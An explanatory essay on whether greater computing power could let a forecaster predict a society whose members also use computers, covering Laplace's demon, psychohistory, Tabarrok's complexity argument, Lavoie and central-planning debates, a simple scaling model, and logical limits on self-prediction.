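# Can computing power predict a society that contains the computers?

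## What it would mean to compute the future of a society

Social forecasting is the attempt to predict what will happen in a society, such as how many people will live in a country, what they will earn, whom they will elect, and whether they will fight. Insurers forecast deaths well, but no one has managed the same for revolutions. Many people suspect that forecasts fail for lack of computing power, and that a big enough computer could predict politics as astronomers have long predicted eclipses. In *Out of Control*, a book about machines and living systems, Kevin Kelly asked: if human society is just a large system of people and machines, "why not construct an apparatus to forecast its future?" As a reason for doubt, he also said that predictions about culture have historically done worse than random guesses.

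Suppose that someone builds a machine with millions of times the computing power of any that exists now, and uses it to predict what a country will look like on a date thirty years away. Computing power here means the number of elementary operations that a machine, or a whole society, can carry out per second. Whether the machine could make the prediction depends a good deal on what it has to predict, which might be the country's population to the nearest million, the name of its head of government, or the whereabouts of every citizen at noon. It also depends on where the machine is. A machine in the capital, whose results people read and act on, has a harder job than one that observes from another planet and sends nothing back.

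### Laplace's intelligence

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace published the classic picture of complete prediction in 1814, in an essay translated into English as *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1902). He began from the principle that nothing happens without a cause, and applied it to human choices as well as to planets. If that is right, the present state of the universe is the effect of its previous state and the cause of its next one. Laplace then imagined an intelligence that knew, at one instant, every force in nature and the position of everything in it, and that was vast enough to analyse all these data. For such an intelligence "nothing would be uncertain", and it could calculate the past as easily as the future. Later writers call it Laplace's demon, although Laplace probably had God in mind, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*.

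The model for this was astronomy. Edmond Halley recognised that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 were a single comet, and predicted that it would return at the end of 1758 or the beginning of 1759. Alexis Clairaut then worked out how Jupiter and Saturn would disturb its path and, after what Laplace calls "immense calculations", put its closest approach to the sun near the start of April 1759. The comet reached that point within weeks of the predicted date. More arithmetic had made the forecast more precise, and people who hope to compute the future of a society expect the same to happen on a larger scale.

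Arithmetic was only part of what Clairaut had, though. Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, separate three powers that the demon needs:

- the true laws by which the world changes from one moment to the next
- the exact state of the world at some starting moment
- the computing power to apply those laws to that state, for any date and as fast as anyone likes

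Neil Lawrence lists the same three powers in *Laplace's Gremlin and Irreducibility* (2026), calling them laws, data and compute, and argues that Laplace was really writing about our lack of them. Laplace did write that the human mind will always remain "infinitely removed" from the intelligence in the thought experiment. A country with an unlimited computer, a poor census and no agreed theory of politics would have the compute but lack the data and the laws.

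Laplace's intelligence also has the advantage of standing outside the world it predicts, so its calculations use up nothing in that world and its conclusions reach nobody who might act on them. In *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, the philosophers Rummens and Cuypers (2009) distinguish external predictability, which is the ability of an observer outside the universe to predict everything in it, from embedded predictability, which is the ability of a person or computer inside the universe to do so. They argue that a universe could run entirely by fixed laws, and so be predictable from outside, yet contain no predictor that could foresee everything, because a prediction made inside the universe is itself a physical event with its own effects.

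A forecaster is any person, program or institution that states what will happen before it happens. An embedded forecaster is part of the system it forecasts, so it also has to predict its own workings and outputs. Every real forecaster of a society is embedded. A central bank is an embedded forecaster of inflation because lenders and unions respond to its figures. A weather service is almost an outsider, since announcing rain doesn't affect whether it rains. A machine that forecasts a country thirty years ahead would be embedded like the central bank, and would have to account for its own electricity use, its owners, and everyone who changes plans because of its results.

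### Psychohistory

The best-known forecaster of societies is a fictional mathematician, Hari Seldon. In Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* stories, which the magazine *Astounding* ran between 1942 and 1950, Seldon and his colleagues practise "psychohistory", an imaginary science that uses statistics to predict how large groups of people will behave. Seldon foresees the fall of a galactic empire and plots the history that will follow it.

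Asimov attached two conditions to psychohistory. First, the population must be enormous, about 75 billion people according to Catherine Greene's *Asimov's Psychohistory* in Daily Philosophy. Peter Turchin's *Psychohistory and Cliodynamics* compares the method with the physics of gases, which ignores the erratic path of each molecule and models the average of billions. (Cliodynamics, Turchin's field, is the mathematical study of historical change.) Second, the population must know nothing of the analysis, so that "its reactions be truly random", a line from the stories quoted in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Psychohistory*.

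These conditions address different problems. A large population lets individual quirks cancel out, so the forecaster does not need to know about them. Secrecy is meant to keep the forecast from disturbing what it predicts, so that forecasters who live inside the world can predict it as if from Laplace's position outside it.

Asimov did not trust either condition to hold, and *The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction* records his strong scepticism about whether psychohistory could work. A mutant known as the Mule can control other people's emotions, and so throws off the averages on his own. In *Isaac Asimov's FOUNDATION Novels*, an essay in *Science Fiction Studies*, the critic Charles Elkins points out that the few who understand Seldon's secret plan also manipulate individuals to keep history on its course. Seldon's forecast therefore comes true partly because a hidden group makes it come true.

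### Kinds of forecast

An exact forecast names one outcome, such as the party that will govern. A probabilistic forecast gives each outcome a probability, perhaps 60% for one party and 40% for its rival. The probabilistic kind is a legitimate forecast in its own right, not a failed attempt at the exact kind, as an example from Laplace shows. Of three urns, one holds only black balls and two hold only white. Someone who knows only this should give a ball from the third urn a one-in-three chance of being black. If they learn that the first urn holds white balls, the chance rises to one half, and if they learn that the second does too, it becomes certainty. The urns stay the same throughout, and each probability is the best anyone could give with the information they had.

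Even unlimited computing power might give only the odds of a future event. In *Computation and Civilization*, the IBM physicist Charles Bennett (2013) imagines a machine that answers almost every practical question instantly. If an outcome depended on quantum events, or on chaos (the growth of tiny differences into large ones), the machine could calculate the correct odds but not the outcome itself. Bennett suspects that next year's election results, at least in some countries, are of this kind. The machine in the capital might therefore work perfectly and still give only 60 to 40 odds on who will govern in thirty years.

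Forecasts also differ in whether they concern individuals or aggregates. *Mind the Gaps* (Dahiya, 2026) recounts how John Graunt drew up the first life table in 1662 from London's weekly bills of mortality, and saw that total deaths were orderly even though individual deaths were unpredictable. Statistical offices now routinely publish such tables. *Opinion Dynamics and Sociophysics* (2007) points out that they hold only if death rates do not shift over the coming decades. Dahiya concludes more broadly that totals have proved predictable only where they are stable. A large population therefore helps a forecaster but is not enough. Millions of people vote in an election, for example, but the result can depend on particular people at a particular moment, so pollsters have to measure opinion afresh.

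A coarse forecast gives totals, averages, trends or probabilities and leaves individual details open. It can still be precise. Greene contrasts Seldon's prediction that a region of the galaxy will split into four kingdoms, which anyone can check by counting, with a prediction that poverty will disappear within a hundred years. People who disagree about what poverty is will never agree on whether the second prediction came true.

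Whether a forecast is secret or published matters because people can respond only to forecasts they hear about. Turchin, who forecast a peak of political violence around 2020, thought Asimov's secrecy condition unnecessary because most people ignore what scientists predict. He felt fairly certain that American policy makers would not take note of "an obscure professor" and avert the peak. He is probably right about obscure professors, but people would be more likely to respond to a machine known for a long record of correct forecasts.

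Forecasting differs from controlling, though the results can look alike. A railway can tell passengers when the train will leave because the railway decides when it leaves. Anyone who scores a powerful institution's forecasts therefore has to ask how much of their success came from foresight. The two activities also mix in practice. The Simulmatics Corporation, founded in 1959, built a "People-Machine" that sorted American voters into types and predicted their responses. It sold its advice to John F. Kennedy's 1960 campaign, which wanted to win the election rather than just describe it, and later claimed credit for the victory. The historian Jill Lepore, whose work Dahiya draws on, found that many of the company's predictions were common sense that carried more authority because they came from a machine. Turchin would put control first, because even a perfect forecast of a bleak future is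 little use to people who can do nothing about it.

### How far ahead

Whether thirty years is a long time to forecast depends on the quantity. The forecast horizon is how far ahead a forecaster can predict before its forecasts are no better than a simple baseline. The simplest baseline, described in *Out of Control*, is that tomorrow will be mostly like today, and it is hard to beat over short spans.

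Laplace also calculated how errors accumulate with each step. If a story passes through twenty witnesses, and each repeats it correctly with probability 9/10, the chance that it arrives intact is (9/10)²⁰, or less than one in eight. Laplace thought that long chains of reasoning about human affairs become less reliable in the same way, because each step is only probable.

The decay can also be sudden. Frigg and colleagues describe two forecasters of the fish stock in a pond. One has the true equation for how the stock changes from week to week, while the other has an equation that is never wrong by more than 0.005 in a single week, on a scale from 0 to 1. Both start with the same 1,024 possible values for today's stock, and both can calculate as fast as they like. After two and four weeks, their probabilities agree fairly well. After eight weeks, their probabilities hardly overlap, and the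 forecaster with the slightly wrong equation gives high odds to outcomes that do not happen. That forecaster's horizon is less than eight weeks, and a faster computer would not extend it.

A horizon therefore depends on both the forecaster and the quantity being forecast. A statistical office can estimate how many seventy-year-olds a country will have in thirty years, because most of them are forty now and already live there, but it may have no idea who will be finance minister in three years.

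### Three senses of complexity

People who doubt that anyone can compute a society's future usually say that a society is too complex, but "complex" has several meanings. The simplest is having many parts. That definition seems wrong, because it makes a heap of sand extremely complex even though the grains are much alike and their order makes no difference.

According to Bar-Yam (2011), most of the other definitions measure either the length of the shortest description of a thing or the time it takes to create it. Mathematicians make description length precise with Kolmogorov complexity. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011) defines the Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols *s*, written *K*(*s*), as the length of the shortest computer program that outputs *s*. A string of a million ones has a very short program, but most strings do not. Fewer than one in a thousand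 strings of zeros and ones of a given length have a program more than ten digits shorter than the string itself.

The amount of computation is a separate matter. *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023) illustrates this with three numbers that the computer scientist Leonard Adleman discussed in 1979. The number 2<sup>136</sup> + 1 has a short description and is easy to compute from it. A random number of similar size has no short description. The largest prime factor of 2<sup>136</sup> + 1 has a short description, but finding its digits requires factoring, which is hard. Bennett measures this work by "logical depth", the running time of the shortest program that produces an object. A random string is shallow because its shortest program does little more than print it.

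A society could be hard to forecast for either reason. Its people might follow simple rules whose consequences take long calculation to work out, like the digits of the prime factor, in which case a forecaster needs a faster computer. But if their behaviour is like the random number, with no description shorter than the behaviour itself, the forecaster needs more information, and a faster computer won't help. A real society presumably presents both difficulties.

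A forecast may also not need much of the detail. Gell-Mann and Lloyd propose "effective complexity", the length of a compressed description of a thing's regularities, leaving out its accidental features. For forecasting, the useful measure of complexity combines these ideas. It is the amount of computation and information needed for a forecast of a given accuracy. By this definition, a country's complexity depends on what is being forecast. The country may be fairly simple for forecasting its population in thirty years but hopelessly complex for forecasting the text of its newspapers.

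### The complexity argument

The economist Alex Tabarrok raised an objection to central planning that also applies to computing a society's future, in Marginal Revolution's *Will an AI Ever Be Able To Centrally Plan an Economy?* (2018). People and firms use computers to make decisions, so the computers are part of the society they would have to predict. More computing power therefore makes the society more complex to forecast, and so does not make it more predictable.

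## The argument that more computing power makes society more complex

In March 2018, Tabarrok argued on the economics blog Marginal Revolution that no AI will ever "perfectly organize a modern economy". He was responding to a question on Quora about whether an AI would ever be able to plan an economy. He saw nothing inherently impossible in an AI running an economy, and he allowed, for the sake of argument, that the computers of 2018 could have run a small economy of the year 1800.

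Unlike the economy of 1800, the modern economy is full of computers. Merchants then made decisions with a ledger and some experience, but modern firms make many of theirs with software, so a planning AI has to take account of what other AIs will recommend. It could do that if it were as far ahead of them as a modern computer is ahead of a ledger, but Tabarrok doesn't expect any AI to get that far ahead. Whenever the planner's machine improves, the machines it has to predict improve too. He concludes that planning gets no easier, "precisely because greater computing power also makes the economy more complex".

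"Perfectly" is a demanding standard, as one reader commented. Tabarrok gives no figures for how fast the economy's complexity grows or how far ahead an AI would need to be. The post ends with "Hat tip: Don Lavoie". Lavoie had died in 2001, and another reader took the line to mean that this is what Lavoie might have said.

### What Lavoie wrote about computers

Don Lavoie was an economist at George Mason University who first trained as a computer scientist. His former student Boettke (2023) recalls in the memoir *Don Lavoie* that Lavoie worked as a programmer in the 1970s and got a computer to imitate Bach, but not jazz.

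As an economist, Lavoie reopened an old dispute about whether a socialist state could plan production rationally. Ludwig von Mises had argued in 1920 that it could not, because a state that abolishes private ownership of factories and raw materials also abolishes their market prices, and without prices planners can't tell which projects are worth their cost. In their foreword to Lavoie's *Rivalry and Central Planning* (1985), Peter Boettke and Virgil Storr explain this with a choice between brick and platinum houses. Even if platinum were the better building material, a builder could tell from its price that other people have more valuable uses for it, but a planner without prices could not. Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner answered Mises with a scheme in which a planning board gives state firms a few simple rules about costs and output. Most economists thought this settled the matter, but Lavoie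 thought it missed the point.

The passage closest to Tabarrok's argument is in Lavoie's other 1985 book, *National Economic Planning*, and an Econlib essay quotes it at length. Lavoie expected great things of computers, but he thought they would help people trade rather than replace markets. He wrote that even if someone invented supercomputers with greater mental powers than people in every respect, the machines would still be more useful "if organized competitively than if organized by a single plan". He thought that minds of any kind achieve more together through a market than one supercomputer could by directing everything.

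Lavoie makes perhaps half of Tabarrok's argument in this passage. He compares many competing machines with one machine that commands, and prefers the many. He doesn't claim there that better computers make the economy more complex, or that a planner's task therefore stays as hard as before. Tabarrok added those claims. They are close to Lavoie's argument, since a planner who can't match the combined intelligence of many machines will probably struggle to predict them.

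Lavoie's main objection to planning was about knowledge. In a passage that AdamSmithWorks' *Extras* (2023) quotes from the same book, he grants that a planning agency could collect large amounts of data. But he argues that the knowledge people act on is scattered among millions of minds, and much of it could not be written on a form. "In the relevant sense of the term," he writes, "the data do not exist." AdamSmithWorks gives the example of shoppers who set out to buy one thing but buy another when they see the prices. Even if they had answered a survey honestly that morning, it would have recorded the wrong purchase.

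Boettke reports that Lavoie defended this view in papers between 1986 and 1990, and that for Lavoie the planner's problem "was never a computational complexity problem". This makes Lavoie's work an awkward source for an argument about computing power. If the facts a planner needs are created only when people trade, then even a planner with an unlimited computer would lack the facts to put into it, and the quality of everyone else's computers would hardly matter.

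In *Economic Chaos or Spontaneous Order?*, Lavoie (1989) argued that modern economies had become far more complex than "any single mind or agency" could consciously plan. But he attributed this complexity to the price system, which lets people adjust to one another's plans without knowing what those plans are. He put economies, like biological evolution, among the processes that are "intelligible but not predictable". Biologists understand evolution well but can't say where it will go next.

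Other writers came closer to Tabarrok's claim about machines. In *Markets and Computation* (1988), Mark Miller and Eric Drexler observed that computing had begun with central planning, when one programmer could manage everything in a small machine. They wrote that "Computers are becoming too complex for central planning" and proposed letting programs trade processor time and memory with one another. Lavoie followed this work closely and wrote an account of its origins in 1990. In 1992, a quarter of a century before Tabarrok, the Spanish economist Jesús Huerta de Soto reached the same conclusion in a book published in English as *Socialism, Economic Calculation and Entrepreneurship*. He wrote in a section heading that the development of computers makes the impossibility of socialism "even more certain". *Is economic calculation impossible in socialism?*, a reply in a Colombian journal, works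 through Huerta de Soto's examples and finds in them either circular reasoning or problems that information technology has already solved.

### From planning to forecasting

All these writers were arguing about planning, which needs forecasts because production takes time. A steelworks may take years to build, so whoever orders one has to judge how much steel people will want when it opens. In 1920 the early Soviet theorists Nikolai Bukharin and Yevgeni Preobrazhensky wrote that the communist state would "know in advance how much labor to assign" to each industry, a line quoted in the Mises Institute's *Why Smarter Computers Won't Make Socialism More Workable*. In practice the top Soviet planners worked with about sixty thousand broad categories of goods, and lower offices divided these into the millions of items that factories made. According to Mises Wire, the Soviet economist Nikolai Fedorenko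 said that computers would need 30,000 years to produce a complete, fully checked plan for one year.

People who favour computerised planning can reply that Fedorenko's figure applies to old machines and old methods. *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning* makes the general point that whether a calculation is feasible depends on how fast the number of arithmetic operations grows with the size of the problem. Nieto and Navarro (2019) argue that computers can now handle an economy with millions of different products. They also reject Lavoie's point about knowledge, arguing that planners could get the information they need without markets. Gmeiner (2020) takes a position in between. He argues that gathering scattered knowledge is still difficult but has become far easier, and that the planners' models explain little about why anyone would follow the plan or invent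 anything new.

Critics of planning have updated their arguments as computers have improved. Moreno-Casas, Espinosa and Wang (2022), in *The political economy of complexity*, examine computerised planning using two meanings of complexity from economics. Computational complexity is the amount of calculation that a problem needs. Dynamic complexity is the tendency of a system to keep changing from within instead of settling down. A faster computer clearly helps with a huge but fixed set of equations, but it is much less clear that it helps when people keep changing the equations. In HumanProgress' *AI Can't Replace Free Markets* (2025), Marian Tupy and Boettke similarly accuse supporters of AI planning of confusing processing data with discovering it. Boettke and Giguère (2026), in *Markets and Machines*, likewise hold that AI cannot close the gaps in what planners know. Caton (2025), in *Hayek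 and the Machines*, instead treats computation as a natural extension of the ideas of Friedrich Hayek, the economist who developed Mises's argument and held that a mind can fully explain only things simpler than itself.

Apart from Caton's, these recent criticisms mostly continue Lavoie's argument about whether the knowledge exists. Tabarrok instead compares the planner's computing power with everyone else's, and his argument would apply even to a planner with perfect data.

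The argument also applies to forecasting, though a forecaster's job differs from a planner's in two ways. A planner needs a goal, while a forecaster only has to say what people will do, whether or not it is wise. In *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi lists as the first requirement of optimal planning a single quantity to maximise, which must depend on the amounts of all the goods and services the economy produces. A planner can also give orders, which most forecasters can't. But both must work out what other people, using their own computers, will decide.

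### The argument in steps

Applied to forecasting, Tabarrok's reasoning becomes the complexity argument, which has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People and firms use computers to make decisions that affect what happens in society.
2. To forecast the society, a forecaster has to predict the results of that computing.
3. The work of predicting them grows at least in proportion to the society's total computing power.
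4. The forecaster's share of the total does not grow.
5. Therefore, more computing power does not make the society more predictable.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to dispute at least one of them. If the work of forecasting grows at least as fast as society's total computing power, and the forecaster's own computing power grows no faster than that total, then it never grows faster than the work.

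People clearly use computers to make important decisions, though some computing matters much more than the rest. It is less clear that a forecaster has to predict the results of that computing in detail. A commenter called Alistair told Tabarrok that, to a planner, a firm using an advanced AI is no different from one run by an inscrutable person, and economists have always had to rely on rough models of inscrutable people. A computer can even make its owner easier to predict. A bakery whose software orders flour whenever the stock falls below ten sacks is easier to forecast than one whose owner orders by feel.

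That works as long as the bakery has no reason to hide its intentions. Another commenter, Doug, replied that even a small chance of deception greatly increases the number of possibilities a forecaster has to consider, and that cryptography suggests concealing something takes less computing than detecting it. Quite a few people on a stock exchange are trying to deceive others, unlike most people in a bakery.

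The argument depends most on its third premise, about growth. Computing power could make an economy more complex while forecasting gets easier, because the difficulty of forecasting depends on whether complexity or computing power grows faster. If complexity doubles each time computing power grows tenfold, the economy becomes more complex without end, but forecasting it still gets easier.

### A simple model

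A little algebra makes this easier to see. The model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented.

Let *C* be the total computing power of a society, and let *s* be the share of it that one forecaster spends on forecasting, so that the forecaster has *sC* operations per second. Suppose that a forecast of a given accuracy, finished in time to be useful, needs *kC*<sup>β</sup> operations per second. The number *k* reflects how hard the particular forecast is, and β is how steeply the work rises as the society's computing power grows. The ratio of what the forecaster has to what the forecast needs is then

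*sC* / *kC*<sup>β</sup> = (*s*/*k*) *C*<sup>1−β</sup>

The forecaster can do the job if this ratio is at least 1. Now let the society's computing power grow a thousandfold, while *s* and *k* stay the same:

| β | Growth in the forecaster's computing power | Growth in the work needed | Change in the ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1,000 times | about 32 times | about 32 times better |
| 1 | 1,000 times | 1,000 times | unchanged |
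| 1.5 | 1,000 times | about 32,000 times | about 32 times worse |

The economy becomes more complex in every row, but the complexity argument holds only in the lower two. The argument therefore assumes that β is at least 1, in addition to assuming that the forecaster's share does not grow.

Whether β is that high depends on what people do with their extra computing power. Suppose the number of separate decision-makers, counting both people and programs, grows as *C*<sup>*a*</sup>, and the work of predicting *N* of them grows as *N*<sup>*b*</sup>. Then β is *a* times *b*. If all the new computing power goes into new programs that each make their own decisions, *a* is 1. If the forecaster can also deal with each program separately, *b* is 1, and so is β. If the forecaster instead has to work out how every program will respond to every other, *b* and β are both 2, because the number of pairs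 grows as the square of the number of programs.

But people may use most of their new computing power to make the same decisions more carefully. A delivery firm with a thousand times the computing power doesn't send out a thousand times as many vans. If the number of decision-makers grows only as the fourth root of computing power, β is 0.5 even when the forecaster has to consider every pair. Better decisions may also be easier to predict, since a forecaster who knows that the firm always finds the shortest route doesn't need to know its drivers' habits.

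There is no reason to expect β to be the same for every forecast about a society. The number of seventy-year-olds in thirty years depends little on computing power, so β is probably close to zero for that forecast. β could be well above 1 for a forecast of a share's price one second from now on an exchange where programs trade with each other. Growth in computing power could therefore make a country's population easier to forecast while making its markets harder to predict.

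The formula is also flawed because it gives the work of forecasting as zero when there are no computers, as if people took no work to predict. Adding a fixed amount of work *h* for predicting the people corrects this and makes the total *h* + *kC*<sup>β</sup>. As long as *h* is by far the larger part, more computing power helps the forecaster whatever β is. If β is 1.5, the ratio improves until predicting the machines takes twice as much work as predicting the people, then gets worse. A modern computer set to run the economy of 1800 would have only the people to predict, which is why Tabarrok can grant that it might succeed. Improved forecasts during the computer age so far wouldn't refute the complexity argument, because the turning point could still lie ahead.

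### Computing that hardly affects events

Much of the world's computing power goes into tasks like showing films, running games and making backup copies, which have little effect on what a society does next. A forecaster could ignore most of this computing. If only one operation in a hundred matters, and β is 1, the work of forecasting falls to a hundredth.

But this gain happens only once and doesn't change β. With β at 1.5, the same assumption cuts the work to a thousandth, but a millionfold rise in computing power would cancel that advantage. The objection defeats the complexity argument only if the share of computing power that affects events keeps shrinking. For example, if a society had a thousand times as much computing power but only 32 times as much of it affected events, and the forecaster's work grew in line with the part that did, β would be about 0.5. That could happen if people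 used most of their new computing power for entertainment, but not if they used it for AI agents that buy, sell and negotiate for them.

A forecaster also has to know which computing to ignore. A commenter called Sure gave Tabarrok's readers an example in which a small calculation has a large effect. Many firms can make the same part from either copper or silver. A central planner sees no difference, so it expects half the firms to ask for each metal. But the firms' software calculates that copper leaves a useful surplus, too small for the planner to see. Every firm asks for copper, the planner has to ration it, and then every firm asks for silver. Yet the planner could have predicted every firm's first request with hardly any computing if it had known one more fact, the value of the leftover copper. The example shows that ignoring small differences can be dangerous, but it doesn't show that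 a forecaster has to copy everyone's calculations.

### A forecaster that owns most of the computing

Tabarrok's claim that no AI will be far ahead of the others is a prediction about ownership and technology, and he gives no evidence for it. A government or a company could conceivably acquire a large part of the economy's computing power, though one commenter assumed that a planner's would be "infinitesimal" compared with the rest.

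In the model, a forecaster can offset a high β by increasing its share of computing power. With β at 1.5, a thousandfold rise in computing power makes the ratio about 32 times worse, but a forecaster whose share meanwhile rose from 1% to 32% would be back where it started. Because no share can exceed 100%, a forecaster starting at 1% can gain at most a factor of a hundred, which a ten-thousandfold rise in computing power would cancel. If β is exactly 1, the gain is permanent. Concentrated ownership is therefore a good answer to the complexity argument when β is at or near 1, but it only delays the problem when β is much higher.

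A company can also own computers without using them to forecast. It might own 60% of a country's computers and rent nearly all of them to customers. Its share in the model would then be small, and it would have to predict its customers' computing too. To raise its share, it would have to turn customers away and lose revenue. The Soviet state owned almost all the computers in the country, but Fedorenko still expected the plan to take 30,000 years because the country had so little computing power in total.

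Lavoie's preference for competing machines doesn't settle the matter either. In the argument under Tabarrok's post, Alistair eventually restated the case against planning as the claim that many AIs will always beat one central AI of equal strength. That is easy to believe if the central AI is only as strong as each of the others, but much less obvious if it has more computing power than all of them combined.

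### A forecaster that gives the orders

A forecaster might also avoid having to predict other machines by commanding them. Like the railway with its timetable, it would not need to predict decisions that it made itself. One of Tabarrok's readers wrote that if the AI is the central planner, the other AIs will have to obey it. Alistair eventually wondered what decisions the local AIs in a planned economy would have left to make.

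In the model, a forecaster that controls nine tenths of the other computers has only the remaining tenth to predict. This cuts the work to 1/10 if β is 1 and to about 1/32 if β is 1.5. The computers it controls can still do other jobs. This is probably the most serious of the three answers to the claim that more computing power cannot make society more predictable.

The difficulty is deciding what orders to give. Sure argued that the machines on the spot will together have more information than the one at the centre. If they pass that information to the centre, some of it gets lost and the orders are worse. If they act on it themselves, they are making the decisions again, and the centre has to predict them. A controller can escape this by giving simple orders, such as to produce the same goods every day, but it then gives up much of what the machines could have done. That loss rules out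 the perfectly organised economy Tabarrok was writing about, though someone who only wanted an economy to be predictable might accept it.

In another passage that Econlib quotes, Lavoie pointed out that a government which controls part of an economy leaves the other parts "free to react in their own ways", and that it cannot fully anticipate how they will react. Tupy and Boettke add that central decisions change the behaviour of entrepreneurs who expect the state to seize their property, and that political influence over prices spoils the data an AI planner would rely on. Lavoie also suggested that bolder attempts at control seem to produce more chaos. His examples included inflation and unemployment in Western countries, which he blamed on government control of money, though many economists would explain them differently.

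These are good reasons to expect trouble from partial control, but they are weaker objections to complete control. Lavoie himself conceded that an agency that really planned everything, if one could exist in a modern economy, could trace all the consequences of its own actions. It would still have to predict its own future decisions, because everything else in the society would depend on them.

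## Why no machine can fully predict itself

A controller that gives every order still has to predict its own decisions, and it can't always do so. Suppose someone asks a machine that can answer only yes or no, "Will your answer to this question be no?" Answering yes would be wrong because the machine didn't answer no, and answering no would be wrong because it did. A faster machine would have the same problem, since both answers are wrong. If the machine stays silent, the correct answer is no, but giving that answer would make it wrong.

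Other people may find the same question easy. A technician who has read the machine's program might see that it answers no whenever it can't work something out, and could write down that answer in advance.

A diagonal argument defeats a predictor by constructing a case that does the opposite of what the predictor says. The name comes from a table with predictors listed down the side and the coming days across the top. Each cell records whether that predictor forecasts that a certain lamp will be on that day. If the lamp is wired to do the opposite of what predictor 1 forecasts for day 1, of what predictor 2 forecasts for day 2, and so on down the diagonal, every predictor on the list will be wrong at least once, however long the list is. But each could still be right on every other day, so a diagonal argument can prove that a predictor makes a mistake without proving that it makes many.

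Alan Turing used this method in 1936 to prove that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop running. Given any program meant to do this, a programmer can write a new program that runs the test on its own code and then does the opposite of the result, running forever if the test predicts that it will stop. Shane Legg later used a similar argument to show that every program for predicting sequences fails on some sequence about as simple as the program itself.

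### Popper's calculating machine

In 1950, the philosopher of science Karl Popper applied this kind of reasoning to physics. He argued that a calculating machine cannot foresee all its own future states, even under the deterministic laws of classical mechanics. Takács explains in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will* that Popper's predictor, like Laplace's intelligence, knows all the laws of physics and can do any relevant calculation, but it is part of the world it predicts.

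Popper saw two obstacles to self-prediction, one physical and one logical. The physical obstacle arises when the machine records its own state. It needs a complete description of that state to calculate its future, but storing the description changes the state and makes the description out of date. A clerk who has to copy every document in an office has the same problem, because each copy is another document. This obstacle may be smaller than it looks, because programmers can write a program that prints its own complete text. A machine can therefore hold a full description of its design, though perhaps not of everything in its memory at each moment.

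The logical obstacle comes from Kurt Gödel, who proved that any consistent set of axioms and rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some statements it can neither prove nor disprove. Popper inferred that a calculating machine likewise cannot answer every question about its own future. Takács points out that this inference holds only if Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which is about formal proofs, also applies to physical predictors.

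Popper returned to the subject in his book *The Open Universe*, where he argued that no calculator can predict its own future. The biologist John Maynard Smith, reviewing the book in the London Review of Books, called this argument reasonable. Popper also drew a much stronger conclusion, that the universe is not deterministic. That doesn't seem to follow because, as Rummens and Cuypers argue, a universe can run entirely by fixed laws even if no predictor inside it can foresee everything.

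### Knowledge that nobody has yet

Popper's other argument is about history, which depends partly on what people know, as the effects of vaccines show. *Karl R. Popper's Refutation of Scientific Determinism* (1999) summarises his view that nobody inside the world can completely predict how knowledge will grow. A forecaster who could write out a theory from the next century today, with the reasons for believing it, would already have the theory, so it would be part of today's knowledge. If nobody can fully predict future knowledge, nobody can fully predict the history it will shape.

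But a forecaster who doesn't know the solution to a problem can often predict that someone will find it. Mathematicians keep finding larger prime numbers, so anyone can sensibly forecast that they will set a new record within twenty years. The forecaster doesn't have to name the number and prove it prime, which would mean making the discovery. Such a forecast is enough for many purposes. Someone who forecasts electricity prices may need to know that batteries will get much cheaper, but probably not the chemistry that will make them so.

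Popper's argument is stronger when the details of a discovery matter. If the cheap battery needs a metal that only two countries mine, those countries will grow rich, but a forecaster who doesn't know the chemistry can't say which countries they are. The argument is stronger still for discoveries that answer questions nobody has asked. A forecaster in 1890 could have predicted faster ships and longer railways, but could hardly have predicted treaties on nuclear weapons, because physicists didn't discover radioactivity until 1896.

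More computing power doesn't remove this difficulty. A machine that could work out the next decade's chemistry would have made the discoveries itself, up to ten years early. If its owners then used or sold them, the decade would no longer match the forecast. To keep its forecast accurate, the machine would also have to work out what people would discover using its discoveries, and what they would discover after that.

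### The person who does the opposite

In 1965 the philosopher Michael Scriven considered people who want to be unpredictable. If a friend predicts that you will order paella, you can order something else to prove the friend wrong. Scriven argued that such a person doesn't even need to hear the prediction if they have the same data and skill as the predictor, because they can repeat the calculation themselves.

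Takács describes a version with lamps, adapted from the philosopher Richard Holton. A superintelligent predictor has to forecast whether a box will light its red lamp or its blue lamp at noon. By 11:59 it must press a button if it expects blue, or leave the button alone if it expects red. A simple circuit in the box detects whether the button has been pressed and lights the lamp the predictor didn't choose. The predictor has unlimited computing power, knows exactly how the box works, and knows that its builders want the prediction to fail, but it still can't signal the right colour. It can correctly forecast only that the lamp will be red if it presses the button and blue if it doesn't, which describes the box perfectly but leaves open which lamp will light.

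David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied to Scriven in 1966 that the predictor and the contrary person can't always both finish calculating. Each has to work out what the other will do, including the other's calculations. Giving one of them more time may therefore give the other more work. Suppose each needs at least one more step than the other takes. If the predictor takes 1,000 steps, the person needs at least 1,001, so the predictor needs at least 1,002, and no pair of numbers meets both requirements. Either the person runs out of time and can't defy the prediction, or the predictor runs out of time and never makes one.

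This is a good reply about a person who has to infer a secret prediction, but it doesn't work for the box with the lamps, which calculates nothing. Once the predictor finishes, the box reverses the result with a single switch.

A predictor has a much easier job if it can keep its prediction secret. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), Aaronson considers Alice, who wants to predict what Bob will do. Bob could defy a prediction that she told him about, so she seals it in an envelope and lets him check it after he has acted. Arguments about self-reference don't rule this out, and in computing terms Alice needs only a little more power than Bob has.

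Philosophers disagree about the source of this "paradox of predictability". According to Rummens and Cuypers, it arises only when the predictor is part of the world, it reveals its prediction to the subject, and the subject does the opposite. In their equations, a correct prediction *P* must equal the event *E*, but a subject who learns *P* and does the opposite makes *E* equal to not-*P*, and nothing satisfies both equations. They conclude that the subject is not unpredictable in any deep sense, since the prediction would have been right if the predictor had not revealed it.

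Victor Gijsbers argued in 2023 that the paradox arises because self-prediction is logically impossible, and that Turing's result about whether programs stop follows from this impossibility. Takács agrees, arguing that once a prediction affects its subject, predictor and subject form one system that would have to predict itself. Rummens and Cuypers's suggestion that a forecaster can hide a forecast from its subjects seems to fit a different case, in which the forecaster studies other people. A forecaster that has to predict its own announcements can't hide them from itself.

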